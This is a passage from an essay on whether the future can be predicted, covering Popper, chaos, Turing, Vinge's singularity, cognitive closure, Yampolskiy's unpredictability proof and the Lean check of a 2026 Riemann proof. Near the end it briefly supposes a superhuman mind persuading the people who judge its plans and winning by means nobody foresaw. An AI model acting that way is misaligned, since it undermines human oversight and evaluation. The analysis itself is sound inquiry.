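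The important word in his claim is "calculable". In 1937 nobody could calculate the chance of a European war, but a well-informed person could say that Britain was more likely to go to war with Germany than with Portugal. That comparison is enough for Nielsen's test, and Keynes had long held that people can rank some probabilities without being able to assign them numbers. His Cambridge colleague Frank Ramsey had gone further in 1926, arguing that a person's willingness to bet reveals a numerical probability for almost anything. Ramsey's argument shows that people can always produce a number, but whether anyone else should trust it depends a good deal on how accurate that person's earlier numbers have been.

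Some questions do lack calculable probabilities, and people have developed ways of making decisions without them. But Keynes did not prove that those probabilities could never be calculated. He was describing the evidence available in 1937 on particular questions, and better evidence or theory can move a question from his list of uncertain things to the list of merely risky ones. For example, the risk of house fires presumably became calculable once people began to keep records.

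### Popper's argument from new knowledge

Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science, did claim a proof. His target was historicism, by which he meant the view that history follows laws from which people can predict its course. Marxism was his main example. He wrote in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* that the book itself had only shown historicism to be a poor method, but that he had since refuted it "for strictly logical reasons". The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the refutation, which in slightly simpler words is:

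1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction.
5. So historicism has a mistaken aim, and it collapses.

Few people would dispute the premise that knowledge influences history. In 1900, someone forecasting the wars of the twentieth century without knowing nuclear physics would have missed the most important weapon. But knowledge influences some things more than others. For example, the number of sixty-year-olds in 2046 depends mainly on how many people are already forty.

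The argument rests almost entirely on the premise that the growth of knowledge is unpredictable. Popper defended it briefly by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blog post explains that if someone in 1957 had known exactly what the internet would be and how it would work, that knowledge would have belonged to 1957. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that people do not have now, it doesn't follow that there will be any. Similarly, a professor who tells students that they cannot answer questions they don't know the answers to has not shown that the exam contains such questions. Mises Wire grants that people in the next century will almost certainly discover things nobody expects. That is a reasonable expectation, but it is based on experience, and Popper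 had promised a logical argument.

Popper accepted that his short defence was not a proof. In *The Open Universe* (1982), he set out at length a separate proof that no scientific predictor, human or mechanical, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Suppose, for example, that a computer has to predict today what it will have calculated by noon tomorrow. If the only way to find out is to go through the calculation, the computer must do all of tomorrow's work today, and then the results are no longer tomorrow's. A faster computer could predict the first one's results, but nobody would then have predicted what the faster one will calculate. A society contains all its own scientists and computers, so there is no faster computer outside it to make the prediction.

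This reasoning applies to complete results that nobody can reach by a shortcut, but people often want to know less than the complete result. Anyone can tell that the product of two large even numbers is divisible by four without multiplying them. Similarly, a person who doesn't have a proof of a theorem can still forecast that mathematicians will find one.

The Riemann hypothesis is a good test of this objection, because people have made forecasts about it without having a proof. On Metaculus, a forecasting site that pools its users' estimates, 63 people forecast whether the hypothesis will be proved true if it is settled by 2100. Their combined estimate was 92 percent. They had good grounds, since computers had checked an enormous number of cases without finding an exception.

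They did much worse on dates. Another question on the same site, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), concerns a set of problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. In November 2025, 230 forecasters gave AI a 38 percent chance of solving the next one. On related questions, the median forecast was September 2031 for the next solution to any of the problems and December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the flow of fluids, in September 2026, and the Riemann proof followed two months later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that forecasters were still forecasting 2035 for the Riemann hypothesis a week before the announcement.

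The record of earlier proofs would not have helped much. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied how long conjectures had waited for a proof and could not reject the simplest possible model, in which each has a 1 percent chance of being proved in any year. The average wait is then 100 years, and the chance of a proof within the first century is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63 percent. Under this model a conjecture's age does not affect its chance of being proved, so the Riemann hypothesis, after 166 years, would still have had a chance of about 1 percent in 2026. But Hisano and Sornette warned against relying on the model, because they had too little data, and the number of mathematicians had grown too much over the period, to draw a meaningful conclusion. Proof dates seem to lie somewhere between events with known odds and events for which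 nobody can defend a probability.

Popper's premise is false as he worded it, since people sometimes predict what science will find. But they cannot know the content of a discovery in advance, and they are often badly wrong about its timing. How much this matters depends on the question. At the beginning of the twentieth century, some people foresaw television without knowing how to build a set, and they did not need to know that to think about its effects on politics or family life. The premise is strongest for discoveries that nobody has yet imagined. A forecaster in 1890 could not have given the odds of finding radioactivity, because nobody had yet conceived of it.

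The conclusion also needs narrowing. Popper wrote that his argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences them. Economists can still test a theory by predicting what will happen under certain conditions. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse, who reviewed the book in *Historical Laws* in 1959, thought it was too early to announce historicism's collapse. Mises Wire, which has no sympathy for Marxism, points out that even if nobody can know the whole future course of history, somebody might know one thing about it, such as that capitalism is doomed. To rule that out, Popper would have to show that the fate of capitalism depends on discoveries nobody can foresee. That may well be true, but it is a claim about economics that logic alone won't establish.

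### Chaos

The limit on predicting chaotic systems comes with a formula. In such a system, two states that start almost alike move apart exponentially. If the error in the first measurement is δ₀, then after a time t it has grown to

δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some tolerance a. Setting δ(T) equal to a and taking logarithms gives

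T = (1/λ) ln(a/δ₀)

If a is the error from forecasting the average for the season, then T is the prediction horizon relative to that baseline.

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days, which is roughly realistic. Then λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. If the tolerance is a hundred times the starting error, T is ln(100)/0.35, or about 13 days. That is close to the two weeks that meteorologists usually give as the limit for daily forecasts.

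Because this limit depends on the logarithm of measurement accuracy, each tenfold improvement in accuracy extends it by only ln(10)/λ, or about 6.6 days. A thirty-day forecast would require measurements about 330 times as accurate as the original ones, and a sixty-day forecast would require measurements more than ten million times as accurate. The real atmosphere is even harder to forecast, because errors in small features such as single thunderstorms grow much faster than errors in large weather systems.

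Yet climate scientists can say a good deal about averages decades ahead, because forecast errors stop growing once two forecasts for the same day differ as much as two randomly chosen days of that season. The weather stays within a limited range of states, and each kind occurs with a fairly steady frequency. That frequency depends on factors such as the strength of sunlight, the shape of the continents and the composition of the air, and hardly at all on today's weather. We can therefore predict that Madrid will be hotter in July than in January, even though we cannot predict whether it will rain there on 10 July next year.

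The air in an office is a more extreme case. *Prediction* (2010), an article on complex systems, notes that each of the roughly 10²⁵ molecules in the room follows a chaotic path that becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. The air's temperature and pressure still obey laws simple enough to teach to schoolchildren.

Averages help less with history than with the atmosphere, which goes through thousands of similar days. Human history happens only once, and some small events change it permanently. If an accident decides which of two countries wins a war, later accidents do not cancel its effect. Chaos therefore allows good forecasts of averages where the underlying conditions are stable or change in known ways, but researchers have to find out case by case whether a particular feature of the future meets that condition.

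### Undecidable questions and coarse answers

Perfect measurements would remove the prediction horizon in a chaotic system, because the initial error δ₀ would be zero, but undecidability limits prediction even for someone who knows the starting state exactly.

Alan Turing proved the best-known case in 1936. Some computer programs eventually stop, while others run forever. Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and every input, which will happen. Suppose there were such a program, called H. Then someone could write another program, D, which takes the text of a program and uses H to determine whether that program would stop if given its own text. If it would stop, D runs forever, and if it would run forever, D stops. When D is given its own text, it must therefore run forever if it stops and stop if it runs forever. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

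A later theorem by Henry Gordon Rice extends this to almost every interesting question about what programs do. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) cites the theorem as one reason to expect limits on predicting intelligent machines. He adds that any physical system that works like a general-purpose computer is unpredictable in the same way.

These results show only that no single method works for all programs. Correct answers about particular programs are still possible. For example, anyone can see that a program that only prints a single word will stop. It is also possible to find out what any program will do in its first million steps by running it for that many steps.

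A different idea, computational irreducibility, matters for questions with a deadline. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no quicker way to learn its state after a million steps than to go through all million. Predicting such a process would take as long as the process does, so the prediction would always come too late. Wolfram suggested that many complex systems in nature are like this. If so, one might conclude that physicists should run simulations instead of looking for laws they can solve.

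The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld tested that conclusion in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* using cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all change together in steps. In the simplest kind, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can show eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Some rules produce patterns that look random.

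Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether a blurred version of each automaton obeys a rule of its own. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and threw away some of the information about each block. Then they looked for a new rule that, when run on the blurred starting state, gives the same result as running the original rule and blurring the final state. They found one for 240 of the 256 rules.

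Rule 146 looks random in detail. Researchers divided its row into blocks of three cells and counted a block as 1 only if all three cells were 1. The row of blocks follows rule 128, under which a block stays 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. Any run of 1s therefore shrinks from both ends until it vanishes. Someone who has given up on predicting the individual cells can still predict exactly how the blocks will die out, with almost no calculation.

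The result has limits. Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible, although it may be. Of the 256 rules, Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of a proof only for rule 110, which can imitate any computer. They reduced it to a rule under which everything becomes 0 after one step. This works because rule 110 never produces the block 01010, so the block can appear only at the start. The simpler rule is therefore correct but predicts little. They had to build an irreducible system that had an informative blurred version, which they did by running rules 110 and 128 side by side and then ignoring rule 110. They also don't know whether they failed to reduce 16 of the rules for some fundamental reason or because the search needed more computing power.

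Even so, one example is enough to show that a system can be irreducible in detail and still predictable in some respects, though not that the questions people most want answered have coarse answers. Nobody has shown that human civilisation is irreducible in Wolfram's sense, or found a coarse description under which it behaves simply.

### Proved and declared limits

A proof of a limit must specify exactly what is impossible. The formula for chaos gives the number of days ahead that a particular quantity can be predicted from data of a given accuracy. Turing's theorem concerns a method that must work for every program. Popper's proof covers a predictor's complete future results, and he stated its limits himself. Because these limits are definite, people can work right up to them. Meteorologists still make forecasts within the horizon, know roughly how much each improvement in their instruments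 will help, and use other methods for the seasons and decades beyond it.

Vinge's 1995 claim that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point" has none of this detail. It leaves out which questions have no answer, who can't answer them or with what information, and which baseline their forecasts would fail to beat. Vinge may have been right about many questions, but a reader can't tell which ones to drop. No forecast, however successful, would clearly count against the claim, because a defender can always say that the forecast dealt with the wrong sort of thing.

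The three proofs also don't show that prediction ends at a particular point in the future, the claim Vinge's picture most depends on. The horizon for weather forecasts moves forward by a day every day. Turing's theorem doesn't depend on the date. New knowledge has always upset predictions, and if it comes faster it will presumably upset more of them, but Popper's argument gives no date at which prediction ends.

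They also do not show that people will be unable to defend probabilities, or that people could not understand the future if they saw it. Good probabilities are possible even for chaotic systems, and weather services publish them daily. Proving that people could not understand something even if they were shown it would require premises about what human minds can grasp, and results about the growth of errors or the behaviour of computer programs do not provide them.

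## Whether humans could understand greater minds

Vinge's premise about human minds came from a comparison with goldfish. In 2008 he told Orban that a goldfish could not understand what the two of them were doing that afternoon, and that things smarter than us would be beyond our understanding in the same way. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Minds greater than ours will shape the future.
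2. Those minds will stand to us as we stand to goldfish.
3. A lesser mind cannot understand a mind that far above it.
4. So the future that greater minds shape is closed to us.

Most of the 1998 commentators granted the first premise, though some expected the change to be slow. In his 1993 paper, also circulated as *Technological Singularity*, Vinge called superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity". The philosopher Max More, one of the thirteen commentators, answered that even a brilliant machine would need money and the cooperation of slower people and firms. If he is right, part of the future would depend for some time on human minds, which we know well.

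The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that nobody can predict what a mind will do without understanding it. This is doubtful, since even a dog that has no idea what an office is may wait at the door at six o'clock for its owner to come home from work.

### Goldfish, insects and computers

Hanson argued in 1998 that comparing humans facing greater minds to goldfish facing humans wrongly assumes that intelligence is a single scale on which no creature can understand anything well above it. In the sciences of language, logic and computation, there is a sharp distinction between general systems, which can express a very wide range of claims, and restricted ones. Goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought about anything, including other goldfish. Humans have general language, so they can at least understand a description of a mind cleverer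 than their own. Hanson allowed that the best theory of the new minds might need concepts nobody had yet developed, but he saw little reason to think that people could not develop them or learn them from someone else.

This is a strong reply, because it explains the goldfish's failure by a limitation that humans don't share. But it does not rule out another threshold above the human level, and one of Hanson's examples now looks weak. He held that some "really stupid" computer programs could already understand almost anything if someone explained it in enough detail, and that Cyc, a project to write down common sense as logical rules, needed much less detail. Cyc's language could express a great deal, but decades of work never gave the program a general understanding of what its rules meant, so being able to state something is evidently not enough to understand it.

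Hal Finney used insects to challenge the third premise. An insect probably has no understanding at all, he wrote, so a fair comparison has to use what it does have, a working model of its surroundings. A butterfly finds flowers and flees from large animals. Its model of a human contains little more than "possible threat, to be avoided", which works reasonably well for a butterfly's purposes. Lice, fleas and cockroaches do even better, since they live off us. Finney concluded that people might predict simple aspects of posthuman behaviour without coming close to understanding posthuman thought.

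The insects' failures make their record less comforting. A butterfly can dodge a net, but its model does not cover a farmer who ploughs up the meadow, and ants carry poisoned bait home to feed the colony. Insects can cope with the kinds of human encounter that their ancestors survived many times, but not with new things that humans do for their own reasons. Finney's argument is enough to refute the "completely unknowable" claim, but the predictions it promises might leave out the events that people would most want to know about.

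Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen, argued that above a certain level minds differ in speed and memory but not in what they can understand. He drew on the theory of computation, in which a machine is Turing-complete if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any known kind of computer can. Very simple machines are Turing-complete, and so is a person with a pencil and enough paper. Sullivan therefore compared the gap between a human and a greater mind to the gap between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes. Vinge's argument required a gap like the one between any computer and a wristwatch, and Sullivan thought that believing in such a gap above us was purely a matter of faith.

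In July 1998, just after Hanson mentioned Sullivan's essay on a mailing list, Eugene Leitl wrote there that it was presumptuous to think nothing could top the "bipedal ape". Sullivan answered that it was no more presumptuous than assuming nobody will invent a programming language that can compute things existing languages cannot.

The weak point in Sullivan's argument is how long understanding might take. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. Someone working through its program by hand, at one position a minute, would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its search and about 68,000 years to find a move that it chose in three minutes. Even then, the person might not know why the move was good, because someone can carry out each step of a calculation without seeing the point of it. Sullivan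 accepted that beings who think a thousand times faster might "swamp us all", and that some ideas might have more parts than a human memory can hold. His claim was about what a broad-minded person could eventually understand, which may be too late for a forecast.

### Vinge's reasons on both sides

Vinge admitted that his intuition in favour of strong unknowability depended partly on assumptions about what superhumans would be like, especially that they would resemble distributed systems, in which many separate computers share the work. He attached to his reply a scenario from 1996 that illustrates this. In it, a worldwide network has billions of nodes, many of superhuman power, and the boundaries between minds keep shifting. Very large minds form to work on a hard problem and then break up into smaller ones, perhaps of only human size. Vinge offered this as one "possible flavor of unknowability",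 since it undermines the idea of a lasting self, on which most of our understanding of other people depends.

The scenario supports him less than he suggested. He based it on bacteria, which exchange genes so freely that the boundaries between their species almost vanish, and on companies, most of whose knowledge survives when they lose to competitors. Biologists and economists study both without assuming a lasting self. People could not understand such a world as a society of persons, but they already have other concepts to try.

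Vinge also described a contrasting view, which he called "a more level-headed view of superhumanity". An interview the year before with Max and Natasha More seems to have influenced him. In it, they discussed whether minds far above the human level were much less likely than human-level machines. He came to think that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no greater than a human intellect. Consciousness is probably a very small part of what our minds do, and we depend on the rest for many things, including creativity. A superhuman might have a decision-maker of roughly human depth at the top and a far more complicated system of lesser processes underneath. To us it would seem a lot like a person with extraordinarily good "intuition".

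People could then understand what such a creature wanted and decided, but not how it arrived at its hunches. This would be inconvenient but familiar, since a strong chess player often cannot say why a move looked right, and a patient can sensibly agree to a test without knowing how an experienced doctor came to suspect a problem. Vinge had no evidence that superhumans would be like this, but if they might be, the second premise is only one possibility among several.

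Vinge also conceded that people who became greater than human might find life after the singularity familiar. He recalled to Orban that the roboticist Hans Moravec was counting on this in 1982 and said, "I intend to ride that curve". This doesn't much help people who have to decide beforehand, with ordinary brains, whether to become greater than human.

### Cognitive closure

The British philosopher Colin McGinn stated the idea behind the goldfish more carefully in his 1989 article "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?". He called a kind of mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that property, even with more time or better teachers. Monkeys may grasp things that rats cannot, and humans may grasp things that monkeys cannot. McGinn saw no reason to expect human minds, which also evolved, to be able to grasp everything.

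His own example was consciousness. He argued that some natural property of the brain explains why it is conscious, but that the only two ways we could form a concept of this property both fail. Through introspection we learn about our experiences but nothing about the brain that produces them. When we observe the brain, we see an object in space, and any concepts we introduce to explain what we see will be physical too. He concluded that the explanation exists but people cannot grasp it.

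McGinn's version doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, because cognitive closure is a relation between a kind of mind and a particular subject. People might be unable to understand what a superhuman mind values but still understand how it trades. To apply the idea to the future, someone has to name the subject that is closed to humans and show that every human route to understanding it fails. McGinn tried to do this for consciousness, but Vinge's comparison with animals doesn't do it for the future.

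The American philosopher Daniel Dennett objected, in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), to McGinn's comparison of people with monkeys. A monkey isn't puzzled by electrons, because it cannot understand the questions about them any more than the answers, whereas people understand the questions about consciousness and free will well enough to be baffled by them. He added that people can in principle understand any of the infinitely many sentences of a language such as English, and asked why they could not understand the series of sentences that best expresses the solution.

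A question can be far easier to understand than its answer. The ancient Greeks understood the question of why the sun shines, but none of them could have followed an answer involving nuclear fusion without years of lessons. Those lessons would presumably have worked, as they do for physics students now, so this example supports Dennett as much as McGinn. The point about sentences has the same gap as Sullivan's point about computers, because a reader can understand each sentence in a long series and still lose the argument. Dennett's objection also doesn't cover questions that greater minds could ask and we could not. Nobody could give an example of such a question even if there were thousands, so the lack of examples doesn't show that there are none.

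Even a proven case of cognitive closure might limit prediction very little. Nobody has explained why brains are conscious, and McGinn may be right that nobody will. Yet anaesthetists can predict very reliably when a patient will lose consciousness and roughly when the patient will regain it.

### Yampolskiy's proof

In the exchange with Sullivan, Leitl gave another reason for his doubts. If he could understand a superintelligence to any meaningful extent, he wrote, then either it was not one or he was its peer. Twenty-one years later Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned a similar thought into a proof about prediction. He set out to show that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions by which a smarter-than-human system will pursue its goals, even if they know the goals. In slightly different words, the proof is:

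1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.
5. This is a contradiction, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

Line 1 has to mean that the person can predict all the decisions, since that is what Yampolskiy wants to deny. Refuting it shows that every predictor will get at least one decision wrong, but not that they will get most of them wrong. If a grandmaster captures her opponent's queen and leaves her own open to capture, even a beginner can predict that the opponent will take it.

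Line 2 holds only if the person makes the predictions by unaided thought and in time to use them. Someone who has read the system's plans can predict its decisions without being able to reach them alone. An engineer can also predict them by running a copy of the program on the same inputs, but then the copy computes the prediction. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on a website that explains mathematics and AI safety, therefore limits the claim to predictions "without machine aid". A reader of the entry asked whether people could work through Deep Blue's program on paper. They could, but each move would take 68,000 years.

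Line 3 equates being as smart as someone with being able to make the same decisions. That is reasonable where there is room to decide better or worse, but in noughts and crosses there is hardly any. Most adults can learn to play it perfectly and can often tell exactly where a superintelligence must put its next cross to avoid losing. Arbital therefore restricts the claim to subjects too complicated for perfect play.

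Line 4 is a definition that compares the system with one person at a time. The proof therefore leaves open what a research group could predict, or what people could predict by using weaker AI systems to study a stronger one.

With these restrictions line 5 is correct, but it is less alarming than it sounds, because the proof works for any gap in intelligence, however small. If we replace the superintelligence and the person with Anna and Ben, and Anna is slightly smarter than Ben, the same five lines prove that Ben cannot accurately predict all of Anna's decisions. He may still know what she will do about most things, for example if they have been married for thirty years.

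Yampolskiy grants that better-than-random prediction remains possible and that his result only limits how good it can be. He also expects much future work on AI safety to consist of finding out what people can predict about intelligent machines. His proof is not enough to support his conclusion that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible, because people can sometimes rule out an action without predicting what will happen instead. For example, a programmer can prove that a particular program never divides by zero without knowing which numbers it will divide.

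### Vingean uncertainty

As a young writer, Vinge tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Campbell was probably right that no writer could portray the character's thoughts. But a novelist can spend a month working out an idea that the character has in a second, and can always write that the character's plan succeeded.

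People are often in the novelist's position with a stronger player. They do not know the moves but are confident of the result, and the name for this combination is Vingean uncertainty. Chess ratings put numbers on it. If a win counts 1 and a draw ½, a player whose Elo rating is d points higher than her opponent's has an expected score of

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Rating lead d | Expected score |
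|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

With a lead of 800 points the exponent is −2, so E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Even if all the points she drops come from draws, she wins about 98 games in 100.

Suppose a much stronger player's opponent can narrow her next move down to four that seem equally likely to him. When she plays one of them, he gains log₂(4) = 2 bits of information. When she wins the game, he gains at most −log₂(0.98), or about 0.03 bits, because he was already at least 98% sure she would win. Yampolskiy suggests, as a simple rule, that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between predictor and predicted. This may be true of moves, but the opposite is true of results, since a wider gap makes the result less surprising.

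A thought experiment shows that confidence in Deep Blue's victory does not come from knowing its moves. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer assigns a probability to every legal move. A second machine picks its moves at random with those probabilities. In any position, the observer has the same expectations about both machines' next moves, yet he expects Deep Blue to win and the random machine to lose. A move he thought unlikely is probably a blunder if the random machine plays it, but probably a good move whose strength he missed if Deep Blue does.

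The observer can reason this way because he knows Deep Blue's goal and the rules of chess. If a grandmaster is secretly letting her nephew win, a spectator who trusts the ratings will confidently predict the wrong winner. Outside chess, a capable agent may use means that nobody has listed. Yampolskiy quotes a description of the extreme case, in which an agent wins by using options that people could not have invented and would not understand even if they glimpsed them.

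How likely this is depends on the subject. Chemists know the rules of chemical reactions so well that they can be confident no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Nobody understands human psychology nearly as well, and new ways of influencing people have often come as a surprise. Yampolskiy also quotes the argument that the tenth century could not have contained the twentieth, although people had the same kind of brain in both. This is a good reason to expect surprises, but it also counts against the goldfish analogy, because a tenth-century child raised in the twentieth century could have learned to understand it.

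The gap in ability must also be large, and people must know that it is. A rating lead of 100 points leaves the result of a single game quite uncertain. If two superhuman minds of similar strength wanted different things, an onlooker would have no idea which would win. Ratings are also based on many earlier games under fixed rules, and the first superhuman mind would have no such record.

Anyone who builds an agent more capable than themselves faces the same uncertainty. Vinge's Principle, as Arbital states it, is that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones where perfect play is out of reach. Deep Blue's programmers gave up being able to predict its moves to build a machine that could beat the best human players. They still knew that it chose moves by searching possible continuations and preferring those that led towards a win. Similarly, a designer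 has to approve a successor without knowing what it will see, think or do. In the formal theory, the successor's actions appear only in general statements, such as "whatever action the successor takes, it will first have shown that the action serves the goal". The designer tries to prove such a statement and leaves the choice of action to the successor.

### Knowing that a result holds

In chess, the rules determine who has won. Mathematics now has a comparable standard in the computer-checked proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows how far people can rely on a result whose proof they could not find for 167 years and still cannot read through and take in as a whole.

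They did have to understand the statement, which is short. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that the hypothesis is that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics for the proof language Lean, already contained a formal version that experts had vetted. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement, and two independent tools confirmed that his theorem was exactly that statement. Two of the programs that then accepted the proof are formally guaranteed never to accept a false one, provided that set theory is sound.

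None of this explained why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein (2026) wrote a guide in the style of ordinary number theory, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of three AI systems. Two days after the announcement, the guide was 265 pages long and its argument still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected distilling the proof's ideas to take years. Taking years to understand the proof would not amount to cognitive closure.

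A more readable proof can be less certain. Torres reports that on the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis. Masullo had worked without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had found problems in the draft with the help of AI models.

People can know results in this way because checking a result is sometimes far easier than finding it. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He said finding the factors had taken him three years of Sundays, but anyone who can do long multiplication can check them in an afternoon. People's position is therefore very different from that of a goldfish, which can neither state the problem nor check the answer.

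The example applies less well to tasks without a clear standard of correctness. Even in mathematics, the guarantee covers less than readers may suppose. Torres summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who argue that when an AI translates a written proof into Lean, a successful check may be no evidence that the written version is correct. They found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. Anyone who trusted the written proof because of the Lean check was therefore relying on a check of a different argument.

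A superhuman mind's plan to make a country better off would be much harder to judge. Nobody has a short definition of "better off" that was vetted in advance. No program could test the plan step by step, because its effects would depend on how millions of people responded. Some might appear only when it was too late to undo them. The mind could also try to persuade the judges, which does not work on a sound proof checker. Some parts of the plan would still have clear tests. Engineers can calculate whether a bridge will carry its load, and doctors can run a trial of a new drug, though the answer takes longer and has a margin of error.

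Vinge came close to this distinction in his reply to Nielsen. He recalled suggesting that after the singularity any goal might be attainable if a human could state it and objectively measure success. He accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that are unattainable, such as efficient solutions to certain computing problems. But people could still tell whether a greater mind had achieved a goal that met Vinge's condition. For other goals, they would have to rely on the mind's past record and their own judgement of the results, much as they now do with human experts.

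## Whether people can see past a paradigm shift

Even if nobody builds a mind greater than ours, we might be unable to know the future because people in it will think with concepts that nobody has invented yet. This version of the claim draws on Thomas Kuhn, an American physicist who became a historian of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that scientists in a mature field normally work within a paradigm, a shared set of theories, methods and model solutions. When too many results don't fit, the field goes into crisis and eventually adopts a new paradigm. Kuhn called the old and new paradigms incommensurable, meaning that they share no vocabulary or standard that would allow a full comparison.

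The word "incommensurable" comes from geometry. The side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. We can still compare their lengths, since the diagonal is between 1.41 and 1.42 times as long as the side. Kuhn likewise held that incommensurable theories can be compared, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* points out.

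### "Mass" in Newton and Einstein

Suppose that two lumps of clay, each with a mass of 1 kilogram, collide head-on and stick together. In Newton's physics the total mass never changes, so the combined lump has a mass of 2 kilograms. In Einstein's physics, mass and energy can turn into each other. A body of mass m moving at speed v has the energy

E = mc² / √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. If each lump moves at 0.6c, the square root is 0.8 and each has an energy of 1.25mc². After the collision the combined lump is at rest. If no energy has escaped, its mass is 2.5 kilograms. At 30 metres per second the extra mass would be only about 10⁻¹⁴ kilograms, and no laboratory balance could detect it in a lump that size.

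Because the two theories agree so closely at everyday speeds, many people regard Newton's as a special case of Einstein's. Kuhn disagreed. He argued that restricting Einstein's laws to speeds much lower than that of light gives equations that look like Newton's, but "mass" in them still means something that can turn into energy. Changing the definition of mass would give Newton's laws, but they would no longer be derived from Einstein's. Kuhn added that people could reinterpret Newton's laws this way only once they had Einstein's theory.

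Whether this amounts to incommensurability is disputed. In *Do Kuhn’s Cases of the Theory-Change from Newtonian to Einsteinian Physics*, Yang (2021) argues that it does not, and quotes Einstein's opinion that general relativity "modified Newton's theory only slightly". McDowell (2025) describes another objection, based on theories that a word can keep referring to the same thing while people's beliefs about it change. People talked about water long before they knew it contained hydrogen. On this view, Newton and Einstein used "mass" to refer to the same thing, and Newton was wrong about some of its properties. Even so, a forecaster in 1850 could not have used Einstein's concept of mass, because nobody had it yet.

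### From missing concepts to an unknowable future

Kuhn was writing about the history of science and did not conclude that the future is unknowable. But his ideas suggest an argument for that conclusion:

1. People in the next period will describe their world with concepts that do not exist yet.
2. A statement made now can use only concepts that exist now.
3. So no statement made now can describe the next period.

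This is close to Popper's argument from new knowledge, in which a forecaster cannot know which new theory will turn out to be right. It goes further in that the forecaster cannot even say what the theory is.

Astronomy illustrates the difficulty. In Ptolemy's system, which put the earth at the centre, "planet" meant a body that wanders around the earth, so the sun was a planet. "Planets orbit the sun" therefore made no sense in Ptolemy's vocabulary. Astronomers had to replace their concept of a planet before they could say what Copernicus meant by it.

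The argument fails because a paradigm shift changes only some concepts. Astronomers using Newton's mechanics calculated that the moon would cover the sun on 29 May 1919. British expeditions used that eclipse to test Einstein's theory, which predicted that the sun would bend starlight twice as much as a calculation based on Newton's theory suggested. Supporters of both theories meant the same thing by "eclipse", "29 May" and the position of a star on a photographic plate. Someone in 1900 could have predicted the eclipse to within seconds without being able to say why it would become famous.

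### Davidson's objection

A defender of the argument might answer that the next shift will be bigger and replace every concept at once. The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought this idea makes no sense. His paper *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) identifies a conceptual scheme with a language, or with a set of languages that people can translate into one another. Two groups then have completely different schemes only if nobody can translate any significant part of one group's language into the other's.

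He asked how we could tell that we had met such a language. To speak is to express detailed beliefs and intentions, and we can hardly attribute detailed beliefs to strangers if we cannot translate anything they say. So any good evidence that they were speaking would also be evidence that we could translate some of what they said. He considered a case where we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we cannot translate Plutonian. This does not help, because we would have only the Saturnians' word that they were translating anything, and we would start to wonder whether we had understood them.

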